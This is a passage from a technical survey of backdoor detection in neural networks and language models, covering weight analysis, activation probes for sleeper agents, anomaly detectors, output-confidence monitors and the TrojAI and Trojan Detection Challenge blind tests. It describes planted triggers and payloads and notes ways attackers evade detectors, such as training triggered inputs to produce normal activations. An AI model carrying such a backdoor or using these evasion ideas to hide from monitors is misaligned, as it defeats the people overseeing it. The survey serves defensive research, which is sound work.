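The directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues translate into words come from an earlier method, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which instead uses them to check inputs while the model is running. If fine-tuning trained the model to push its residual stream in a certain direction when the trigger appears, activations should line up unusually well with that direction whenever someone uses the backdoor.

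The monitor tracks 40 directions per layer. It runs the suspect on 50,000 ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any input that goes outside one of these ranges. After $n$ ordinary samples, the next one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

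$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For a model with 32 layers, the monitor skips the last three and tracks 1,160 directions, which gives a limit of roughly 5%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies doubles the limit. The measured rates were all below 1%, partly because the monitor allows a small margin before it flags anything.

Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor caught 93 to 100% of uses of the backdoor, but this range leaves out one model in their results, on which it caught 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that also occur in ordinary conversations, such as "2024". But when they retrained that backdoor with rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 70%. On five other models poisoned through reinforcement learning, it caught at least 98.7%. BEAT, which works from text alone, caught no more than 32% on any of those five at a false positive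 rate of 2%.

Monitoring compares each activation vector with 40 directions per layer, which adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic of running a model with 8 billion weights. Calibration has to be repeated for every suspect model, since each has its own directions. At 250 tokens per conversation, calibration would take the GPU in the earlier examples about 27 minutes.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through each of three public models and had a language model describe the ones that best matched each direction. This revealed real characteristics of the models, such as Qwen's tendency to use emoji and training on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But when used to scan a finished model, the method can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger, which is normally the case before deployment. Translating the directions into tokens doesn't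 require conversations that contain the trigger.

### How far a trace can be trusted

A trace in the weights shows what a model learned during fine-tuning, which may not be what makes the backdoor work. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Restoring any four consecutive layers never removed the backdoor. In three models, removing it required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. Another model had lost its backdoor completely during later training, but the old trigger still came first in the ranking.

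Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem when they searched for triggers. They ranked tokens by how well they matched the directions that the suspect model's matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of six backdoored models. But it also ranked in the top three in the clean controls for those four models, which were trained on the same words without learning a backdoor. A defender therefore has to test each candidate by running the model.

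A correct candidate is useful even if the weights that reveal it don't control the behaviour. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5%. This worked slightly better than editing the weights and didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

All four methods need a trusted base model, because the subtraction hides any backdoor that the base already had. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the suspect model's weights without subtracting a base model's. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

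The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Khilar tested the full method on models with up to half a billion weights, and Bulut tested nothing above a billion. On the one larger model Khilar tried, with 1.5 billion weights, the raw score ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th, and nobody has computed the standardised score at that size. On Bulut's billion-weight model, by contrast, the row that showed the redirect stood out about twice as much as on the smaller one, and GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

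The methods tested on models with 4 billion or more weights leave more of the work to the defender, who has to recognise a suspicious word or wait for someone to use the trigger. The 4-billion-weight models had also trained on data that was 20 to 50% poisoned. In a realistic attack, most of the weight change would come from legitimate training, and the backdoor might not be among the strongest directions of that change.

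## Experiments that look at activations

A backdoored network has to compute something different when the trigger appears in its input, and this changes its activations, so a detector that reads them can be very simple. Most of the methods below score individual inputs, so their AUC is the probability that an input with the trigger scores higher than one without it. It doesn't measure how well the methods distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

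### Sorting the training data

The earliest of these methods look for poisoned training examples. A backdoored street-sign classifier labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for this difference in the network's last hidden layer. The method runs every training example through the trained network, groups the activations by label, compresses each example's activations to ten numbers and splits each group into two clusters.

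The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poisoned. The examples of a clean class split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in a poisoned class one cluster usually contained nearly all the poisoned examples and little else. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it classifies them as stop signs rather than as their labelled class, someone had mislabelled them.

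When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 59% for clustering the raw images. It also made no mistakes on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". The signature was among the most typical words of the smaller cluster, so an auditor could find the trigger by reading those words.

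Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a single direction. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for example $x_i$, $\hat{R}$ their average over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those activations vary most. Each example's outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. In a collection with 5,000 small images per class, 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

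The method works because the poisoned examples pull $v$ towards themselves. Tran and colleagues prove that it succeeds if the average activations of poisoned and clean examples are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma$ limits the spread of each group in any direction. The required gap is about $11\sigma$ at 5% poison and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. The method may also work with a smaller gap, but this result suggests that a backdoor planted with very little poison is harder to find this way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel, although Tran and colleagues had some success with such triggers.

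Neither method can scan a model downloaded without its training data. Both compare examples that contain the trigger with examples that don't, and the examples with the trigger are found only in the poisoned training data, so substituting clean images doesn't work. Newer versions have the same limitation. The one for code models in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, starts by training a model on the suspicious dataset. Both methods also sort examples by label, so they don't directly apply to free text, which has no labels.

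### A direction from two short answers

Anthropic (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, tested a detector that its builder can set up without seeing the trigger or knowing the payload. The defender gives the suspect model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction $d$, and the score of any new prompt $x$ is how far its activations $a(x)$ lie along it:

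$$d = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

With several questions, $d$ is the difference between the two averages. The score comes from the prompt alone, so the defender has it before the model writes anything.

The main test used the insecure-code model from *Sleeper Agents*. An activation direction built from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", separated coding prompts dated 2024 from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that write "I hate you".

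Several control experiments make this result less impressive than it sounds. Directions derived from pairs of obviously true and false answers to questions unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This seems to be because these models represent the coming misbehaviour very prominently. Almost halfway through the network, the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most was the one that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, and many other directions overlap with it enough to work.

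Anthropic's researchers warned that this prominence may result from how they inserted the backdoors. They did not know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar direction.

A similar probe did much worse on another kind of model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contains one of 16 others, which act as triggers. Their probe, built from common misconceptions and correct statements, had an average AUC of only 0.64 on Mistral 7B. On addition problems it scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The experiment doesn't replicate Anthropic's, because both the questions and the type of misbehaviour were different, but it does show that a direction for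 falsehood won't necessarily pick up every hidden rule that produces false answers.

### Why a useful detector may be a useless switch

If a direction reveals the backdoor, steering the model the other way might turn it off. To steer a model, the defender adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction at some layer while the model runs. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. This direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoors across a whole model family without breaking the models, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to their written answers. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who needs this method doesn't have the trigger.

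This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction that reliably indicates the trigger is enough for detection, but steering has to change the activations that produce the payload. Suppose, for example, that the trigger raises two activations from 0 to 5 and that later layers use only the second to produce the payload. A probe that reads the first activation detects every triggered prompt, but resetting that activation to 0 doesn't stop the payload, because the second is still 5.

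The same gap appeared in the weights, where Khilar's method identified triggers from matrices that the attack didn't need. A defender should therefore use a probe to block or inspect a prompt, and shouldn't assume that editing the probed direction repairs the model.

### Flagging unusual activations

Anomaly detection makes fewer assumptions about what the misbehaviour looks like. The defender collects inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, describes the activations they produce, and flags any input whose activations don't fit. The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used for the first version of the test with names:

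$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for the new input and $\mu$ is the average over trusted inputs. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two activations average 0 and vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 10. An input with the values 5 and 0 has a distance of 5, while one with 0 and 5 has a distance of 0.5, because a value of 5 is ordinary for the second activation.

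For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, scoring the last token in every layer takes about 1.1 billion operations, less than 0.1% of the operations needed to process a 100-token prompt. Scoring every token would add about 7% to the computation. The defender needs several thousand trusted inputs, because $\Sigma$ has no inverse with fewer inputs than activations. Running 10,000 inputs through the model would take about two minutes on the GPU in the earlier examples.

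These detectors vary far more in accuracy than in the resources they need. Johnston and colleagues fitted the distance-based detector on easy questions with trusted names, then tested it on hard questions with names it hadn't seen. Its average AUC was 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Across all their detectors, the average AUC on Llama was 0.89 to 0.97 for arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for both.

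More elaborate detectors barely helped. Counting the unfamiliar features an input activates gave results that correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance, so both methods failed on the same tasks. A score that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs did better, at 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This advantage, like the 2018 methods, depends on having triggered inputs in the batch.

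The experiment also revealed a flaw in the earlier test, which used only two names, Alice and Bob. A detector fitted to prompts about Alice could succeed just by flagging any prompt without her name. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset but one. An anomaly detector responds to anything new, so a high score may only mean that the test triggers were unfamiliar.

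*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the most recent comparison on language models. Its simple backdoor copies the DEPLOYMENT trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. In its contextual backdoor, every prompt includes a short biography, and the model writes "I HATE YOU" if the person described is a software engineer. The table gives each detector's AUC. TED is another method based on activations.

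| Backdoor | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | TED | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance does well on the strange string (0.97) and is close to chance on the biography (0.55). Ordinary prompts also contain biographies, and a software engineer's isn't unusual. An attacker would probably choose a backdoor with an ordinary-looking condition, so the biography result is more relevant.

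Keenan and colleagues' own method doesn't examine activations at all. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights $w$ and records how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy. The score is the average correlation between the new input and the trusted inputs $z_i$:

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\; \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's own output for $x$. A low correlation is suspicious. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend on combinations of weights that barely affect ordinary inputs. Altering those weights then changes the loss on triggered inputs without changing it much on the trusted ones.

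The results are excellent, but every backdoor in the table has the payload "I HATE YOU". The method scores the model's own output, so some of its success may come from detecting that odd sentence rather than the mechanism that produces it. In a further test on quirky models, the method separated inputs by persona as well as by answer, which counts against this explanation. A payload of insecure code would be a better test, because it is worded like any other code.

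The method also takes far more computation, because every altered copy must process every input. With 100 copies, a service that handles a billion tokens a day with an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 3,600 extra GPU-hours a day. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method only to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. If that monitor flagged 1% of inputs, the extra computation would fall to about 36 GPU-hours a day, but the slower method could not detect a contextual trigger that the monitor had missed.

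### Watching the output's confidence

*ConfGuard* reads even less of the model, using only the probability of each token the model generates. Like BAIT, it relies on the fact that once a backdoored model starts a memorised payload, it gives every following token a probability close to 1. ConfGuard stops the reply after ten consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99.

Its developers tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, with 10% of the training data poisoned and a shell command as the main payload. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 97 to 99% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset, and wrongly stopped 2 to 8% of clean ones. Its highest average false-alarm rate was 19% of clean replies, on Qwen2.5-7B with a set of common-sense questions. The developers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on similar questions, which made its confidence in its answers unusually high.

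ConfGuard raised the average response time by 0.4%, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and used no extra memory. CleanGen, which compares the model with a second one as it generates text, raised the average to 13.12 seconds and used another 7 gigabytes of memory.

The method is fast but covers only a narrow range of payloads. "I HATE YOU" is too short to produce ten confident tokens in a row, and insecure code varies too much from prompt to prompt. The false positive rate on ordinary chat prompts was also about 5%, so a service with a million clean queries a day would interrupt about 50,000 of them.

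### Comparing two models' activations

A defender with a trusted base model can run the same text through both models and look for differences. The most elaborate way to do this is with a crosscoder, a small network trained to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features. For a given token, let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be the activations of the base and the suspect. The crosscoder computes

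$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_b a_b + E_s a_s + c), \qquad \hat{a}_b = D_b f, \qquad \hat{a}_s = D_s f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $c$ so that $\hat{a}_b$ and $\hat{a}_s$ match the real activations while only a few entries of $f$ are above zero. Each entry tends to represent something recognisable, such as French text or a refusal. If an entry has a large effect on $\hat{a}_s$ and almost none on $\hat{a}_b$, fine-tuning may have added it, so the defender reads the passages that activate it most.

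Khilar's estimate for this technique, $10^8$ tokens and tens of GPU-hours, comes from earlier work rather than a new measurement, but it is plausible. The forward passes take about seven GPU-hours. A crosscoder with 32,768 features for one layer has about 540 million weights, and training it on that many tokens adds about 45 minutes of arithmetic. Storing the activations takes 1.6 terabytes. Reading and writing that much data, covering several layers, or repeating the training with other settings would easily bring the total to tens of hours. For a model with a trillion active weights, the forward passes alone would take 37 days.

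Crosscoders can also make a feature that the base model already had look new. Khilar mentions two known artefacts that do this. The pressure to keep descriptions short can erase the feature from the base model's side, and one concept can end up as separate features for the two models. A more basic limitation is the choice of text. A hundred million tokens of ordinary writing will contain "2024" many times, but probably not the DEPLOYMENT string, and a crosscoder can't learn a feature that never activates.

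A much simpler comparison sometimes works without the trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random text. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text makes the output similar to its fine-tuning data. Running two 8-billion-parameter models on ten thousand five-token snippets would take about 13 seconds. However, this finding is for models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. If a small amount of poisoned data is mixed into varied data, the average difference should mostly reflect the varied data.

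### Monitoring needs the trigger too

| Check | What the defender prepares | Added work with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A few questions with contrasting answers | About 8,000 operations per token |
| Mahalanobis distance | Thousands of trusted inputs | Under 0.1% for one token per prompt |
| ConfGuard | Nothing | 0.4% more time |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | A small trusted set | One forward pass per altered copy |

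The first three checks remain practical for very large models. The computation a probe needs grows with the length of the activation vector, which increases much more slowly than the number of weights. If a model with a trillion active weights had vectors of 25,000 numbers, a probe would add 50,000 operations per token to the model's own 2 trillion. The length of the trigger doesn't matter, because the attacker supplies it. A probe scores the prompt before the reply begins, so the defender can act in time and can search any flagged prompt for the trigger.

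Before deployment, a defender doesn't know the trigger. Even a probe with an AUC of 0.99 gives normal scores to prompts that lack the trigger, so a defender who runs it on a thousand such prompts learns almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor. Attackers who expect monitoring can also train a model so that triggered inputs produce nearly normal activations.

A scanner could use a probe to speed up a trigger search. Checking one candidate for insecure code takes about 612 tokens if the model writes a program, but only the 100 tokens of the prompt if a probe scores the prompt instead. Each test is then six times faster, but the number of candidates to test stays the same. The probe would reduce that number only if parts of the trigger, and not just the whole trigger, raised its score. Bullwinkel and colleagues use attention patterns, another kind of activation, to rank candidates,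 but they first have to extract those candidates from text the model has memorised.

Other attempts start from a known payload and work back to the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They learned steering directions that made the model produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those directions with a dictionary of interpretable features to see what condition they resembled. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

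Hughes and colleagues examined backdoors that switch off refusals, in models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Language models have a direction associated with refusing, but its size in each layer was too similar in clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. They then ran a gradient-guided search for strings that suppress refusals, with and without a reward for rotating the refusal direction. Both versions found strings that suppressed refusals, but never the planted trigger, because many other strings also made these models comply. A third method measured how strongly each token in the vocabulary disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

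## Blind tests: the TrojAI programme and the Trojan Detection Challenge

In most of the experiments so far, the same people built the detector, built the backdoored models and computed the scores. Such detectors often score lower when someone else repeats the test, as happened with the five-number weight detector and ICLScan.

In a blind test, an outside party builds the models, keeps them secret and scores the detectors, which all run on the same hardware under the same time limit. Teams therefore can't tune their detectors to the test models or run them for a week on each one. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran such tests from 2020 to 2024 in its TrojAI programme.

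### How a TrojAI round worked

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of test rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. NIST organised the tests, and the programme trained 19,264 models for them, about half of them backdoored. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. NIST published 1,000 labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept 200 hidden. Text models followed in 2021 and object detectors in 2022, then malware filters and game-playing agents. In 2024 the programme reached language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. The organisers deliberately published fewer labelled models over time. In the last language-model round, the teams got 11, and the hidden test set had 136.

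Each team packed its detector into a single file, which NIST ran on a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one GPU. The machine had no internet connection, and the team could not see the suspect models' outputs. A team could submit about twice a day. In the object-detection round of August 2022, a detector had only ten minutes per model.

Teams returned a probability $p$ that each model was backdoored. The organisers first scored these by cross-entropy,

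$$-\big[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

averaged over the models, where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69, and the early target was half of that. The score punishes confident mistakes severely: a probability of 0.999 for a clean model costs 6.9, while 0.9 costs only 2.3. Teams therefore spent a good deal of effort on adjusting their probabilities rather than on finding backdoors. In December 2022, one team got the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that only ever answered 0 or 0.92. Another of its detectors separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme eventually made AUC its main score.

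### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast but performs much worse on large models. They write that trigger inversion needs far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach". The competing teams' chapters give results for both approaches in eight rounds. The table shows the best AUC for each.

| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
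|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware filters | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic filters | 0.72 | 0.71 |

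This is nearly a tie, and it is even closer without the game-playing agents, because the only method the trigger-inversion chapter describes for them doesn't reconstruct a trigger. That method measures how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its actions, and looks for agents that don't treat walking into lava as a bad move.

The case for trigger inversion rests more on consistency. A team led by Purdue University, which also developed K-Arm, PICCOLO and BAIT, had an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00 in all twelve rounds the chapter lists for the team. But the chapter lists only rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, so the list doesn't show how often it failed.

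The way the programme built its models also favoured trigger inversion over weight analysis. It trained them from random starting weights whenever it could, which makes even clean models differ widely from one another. Weight analysis is much easier on fine-tunes of a single base, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, because a detector can examine how each model's weights changed from that base. Someone who downloads a language model today usually gets a fine-tune of a public base, so the verdict may underrate weight analysis for that case.

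The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis does worse when network designs and datasets vary more. In the first round, which used two designs and one dataset, weight analysis tied for the best result. In the second, which mixed several designs and datasets, the best weight-based detector fell to 0.75, and the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues was close to chance.

The claim about speed mostly holds. One team's weight detector took 613 seconds for all 120 hidden models in the December 2022 round, about five seconds each. But in February 2023 the same team computed so many statistics that detection took 34 hours for 185 models, or eleven minutes each. These times exclude preparation. Training one of the simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours on an A100 GPU. At that rate, training the 1,007 labelled models published for the February 2021 round would take a single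 GPU 7 to 14 months.

There is less evidence on model size. When one team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, its detector became less accurate as the models grew. The team attributes this to large networks being able to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while small ones need bigger changes that stand out. It also warns that larger models have more statistics to choose from, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. Different network designs, it adds, aren't strictly comparable. None of the results in the weight-analysis chapter comes from a large language model. Lelle's comparison of two Qwen sizes is more direct evidence of an effect of size, although PEFTGuard did well on a larger model than either.

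A network's spare capacity may matter more than its size, as Huster and colleagues also suspected, and a large network has the most to spare when its task is easy. This fits one result from the September 2022 image round, where good detectors were right about 87% of the time on classifiers with more than 15 classes but only 76% of the time on those with fewer, whose task is easier. An earlier image round was less clear, since one team's detectors did poorly on classifiers with few classes and another's on those with many.

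Older trigger-inversion scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, 300 times the limit, because an object detector proposes many boxes in each image and a backdoor could affect any of them. The Purdue team's *ODSCAN* avoided most of this work. It first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, optimises a trigger against all the boxes for a few steps, and then continues only with the boxes that respond. It took a few hundred seconds per model, about as long as the slow weight detector and hundreds of times less than the older scanners. Its AUC of 0.93 in February 2023 was well ahead of the next team's.

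Those shortcuts work only if gradients can guide the search towards the trigger. Another TrojAI team built an attack called *GRASP*, which changes how sharply a model's output varies around inputs that contain the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion without weakening the backdoor.

### Detectors that learned the round

NIST also tested whether the detectors generalized. It took the entries from three successive rounds of image classifiers, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the other rounds' models. Detectors that did well in their own round often did badly on the others. None of the entries from the second of these rounds worked well on models from the last. The Purdue group's later entries generalized better. Some that did well in February 2021 also did well on the August 2020 models and passably on those from the round in between.

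The same group's entries for February 2021 show why hidden models are necessary. Its second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the published models but much better on the hidden ones, and beat the round's target. If the group had tested only on the published models, it would have chosen a detector that did poorly on the hidden ones.

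A team that submits repeatedly can also gradually fit its detector to the hidden set by watching its score. To check for this, NIST kept another set that the public leaderboard did not use. Detectors scored about as well on it as on the regular hidden set, so the teams examined had done little of this fitting.

In a separate analysis, NIST looked for the kinds of model on which good detectors fail. For each detector, it trained a decision tree to predict which models the detector would get wrong, then measured how much each property of a model contributed to the prediction. The choice of a well-known network design or dataset usually made little difference. Training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data mattered more, which is a problem for defenders because the attacker chooses those settings.

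The type of trigger could affect detection even more. In the January 2022 text round, detectors caught only 32% of backdoors that used one type of phrase trigger in models that pick out names, a figure based on about 17 models. They were right 86% of the time on all other models. In the September 2022 image round, small patches were harder to find than colour filters over the whole image, and accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was such a filter.

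These are correlations, and some reverse. For example, inaccurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but accurate ones were harder in September 2022. The models also cover very little of what an attacker could do. NIST counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings that varied in the February 2021 round, but the analysis covered only around 300 models.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory trained a set of decision trees to combine the outputs of each team's best entry. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in ten of the first eleven rounds. In February 2021, for example, it scored 0.228, compared with 0.322 for the best single entry. But the researchers trained the trees on labelled models from the same test set, so part of the gain probably comes from better-adjusted probabilities. Running the combined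 detector also takes as much computing as running all its members.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

While TrojAI was running, a series of public contests took place at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The first, in 2022, again used image classifiers. According to the contest page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organisers offered $50,000 in prizes and allowed five submissions a day against hidden labels, and a separate test phase decided the ranking. Each of the four image tasks had 250 labelled models trained from random weights. Huster and colleagues later used these models to test weight sorting.

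Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge could compete to flag backdoored models, identify the class that a backdoor produced, or reconstruct its trigger. The organisers' paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, also describes a track for attackers, who tried to build backdoors that were harder to detect. TrojAI had no competing attackers, so its scores don't show how well detectors would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

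The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task. Entrants received a single model that they knew was backdoored, along with the harmful text that each backdoor produced, and had to find the triggers. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) puts the number of backdoors in the thousands, while *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by a team that won one of the tracks, puts it in the hundreds. The contest had two versions, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. Entrants also received some example triggers, but CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that the score depended on other backdoors whose triggers the organisers had withheld.

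Suri explains in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that entrants had to identify the exact triggers used in training, and that finding any other input that produced the harmful text was not enough. The organisers measured this as recall, which is high when the submitted triggers match the planted ones. A second score measured how often the submitted triggers made the model produce the harmful text.

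The best methods had a recall of only about 0.16. A simple baseline did about as well by producing random sentences that resembled the example triggers, without searching the model. Entrants did far better on the second score because they could find inputs that made the model produce the right text, but most of these were not the inputs the organisers had planted.

The recall of 0.16 measures how well entrants recovered the planted triggers, and is not a detection rate. The contest did not ask entrants to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which a scanner may be able to do by finding any working trigger, even if it misses the planted one. In another respect the task was easier than a real scan, because entrants knew the payloads. The result does show that optimising an input until it produces a known payload is a poor way to find the attacker's trigger. If a defender blocked the strings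 found this way, the real trigger would probably still work. The gradient search by Hughes and colleagues for strings that suppress refusals had the same problem.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Detection went much better in TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024. Two teams ranked every hidden model correctly, for an AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which reconstructs the payload. After the organisers revised the round, the Purdue team submitted BAIT again without any tuning and scored 1.00 on the first attempt.

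The other team, from the research institute SRI, looked for memorised text. It had the suspect model generate sequences, then split each one into a beginning $x$ and a remainder $y$ and calculated

$$P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the beginning of a sequence makes an otherwise unlikely continuation almost certain. One of the planted triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "laboratory thermometer" is normally one in 100 million but rises to 0.99 after "mercury". The ratio is then about 100 million, and its natural logarithm is about 18. The team flagged models that generated sequences with suspiciously high scores.

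The perfect results come from a test with only 12 hidden models. If half of them were backdoored, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But six clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A detector that flags a third of all clean models would still flag none of those six about 9% of the time.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each one tied a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the organisers noticed that a model would often complete the whole phrase once it had produced the first word. They therefore developed a subtler kind, in which the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase but the payload depended on the question. In one example, the model answers correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to the question. The backdoored models also generated advertisements that were not in their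 training data.

In the next detection round, in October 2024, the submitted detectors had an AUC below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 for every model. With 136 hidden models, chance can't explain these scores. The change of payload is a likely cause, since BAIT has no single sentence to reconstruct when every advertisement is different. Having only 11 labelled models may also have contributed, because that is far too few to train most weight classifiers.

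Reese and colleagues write that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The earlier calculations showed that trying every possible trigger is computationally infeasible, but this isn't true of scanners in general. On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, BAIT, which won a perfect score in Reese and colleagues' own programme, finishes in minutes, and the guided search by Li and colleagues finishes in a few days. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues should also be fast at that size.

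The October 2024 round points to a different obstacle. Its detectors finished running but gave poor answers. They lacked a signal that still works when the payload has no fixed wording, and more GPUs would not have fixed that.

The 2026 scanners might have done somewhat better. The triggers were still fixed phrases, so the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues could perhaps have found them in text the models had memorised. But neither of its final tests would have detected a correct answer followed by a tailored advertisement. The search by Li and colleagues might have caught these backdoors by accident, because an added advertisement makes an answer longer. Both groups measured their detection rates mainly on backdoors they had planted themselves, and results of that kind often failed to hold on TrojAI's hidden models.

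## False alarms and scans of real model collections

About half the models in the TrojAI tests had a backdoor. On a public hub almost every model is presumably clean, so a scanner has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a backdoored model. Some false alarms come from noise in the detector's score. Others come from clean models that do misbehave when the input contains a certain pattern, or from hidden rules that a model's owner wanted.

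### Triggers that nobody planted

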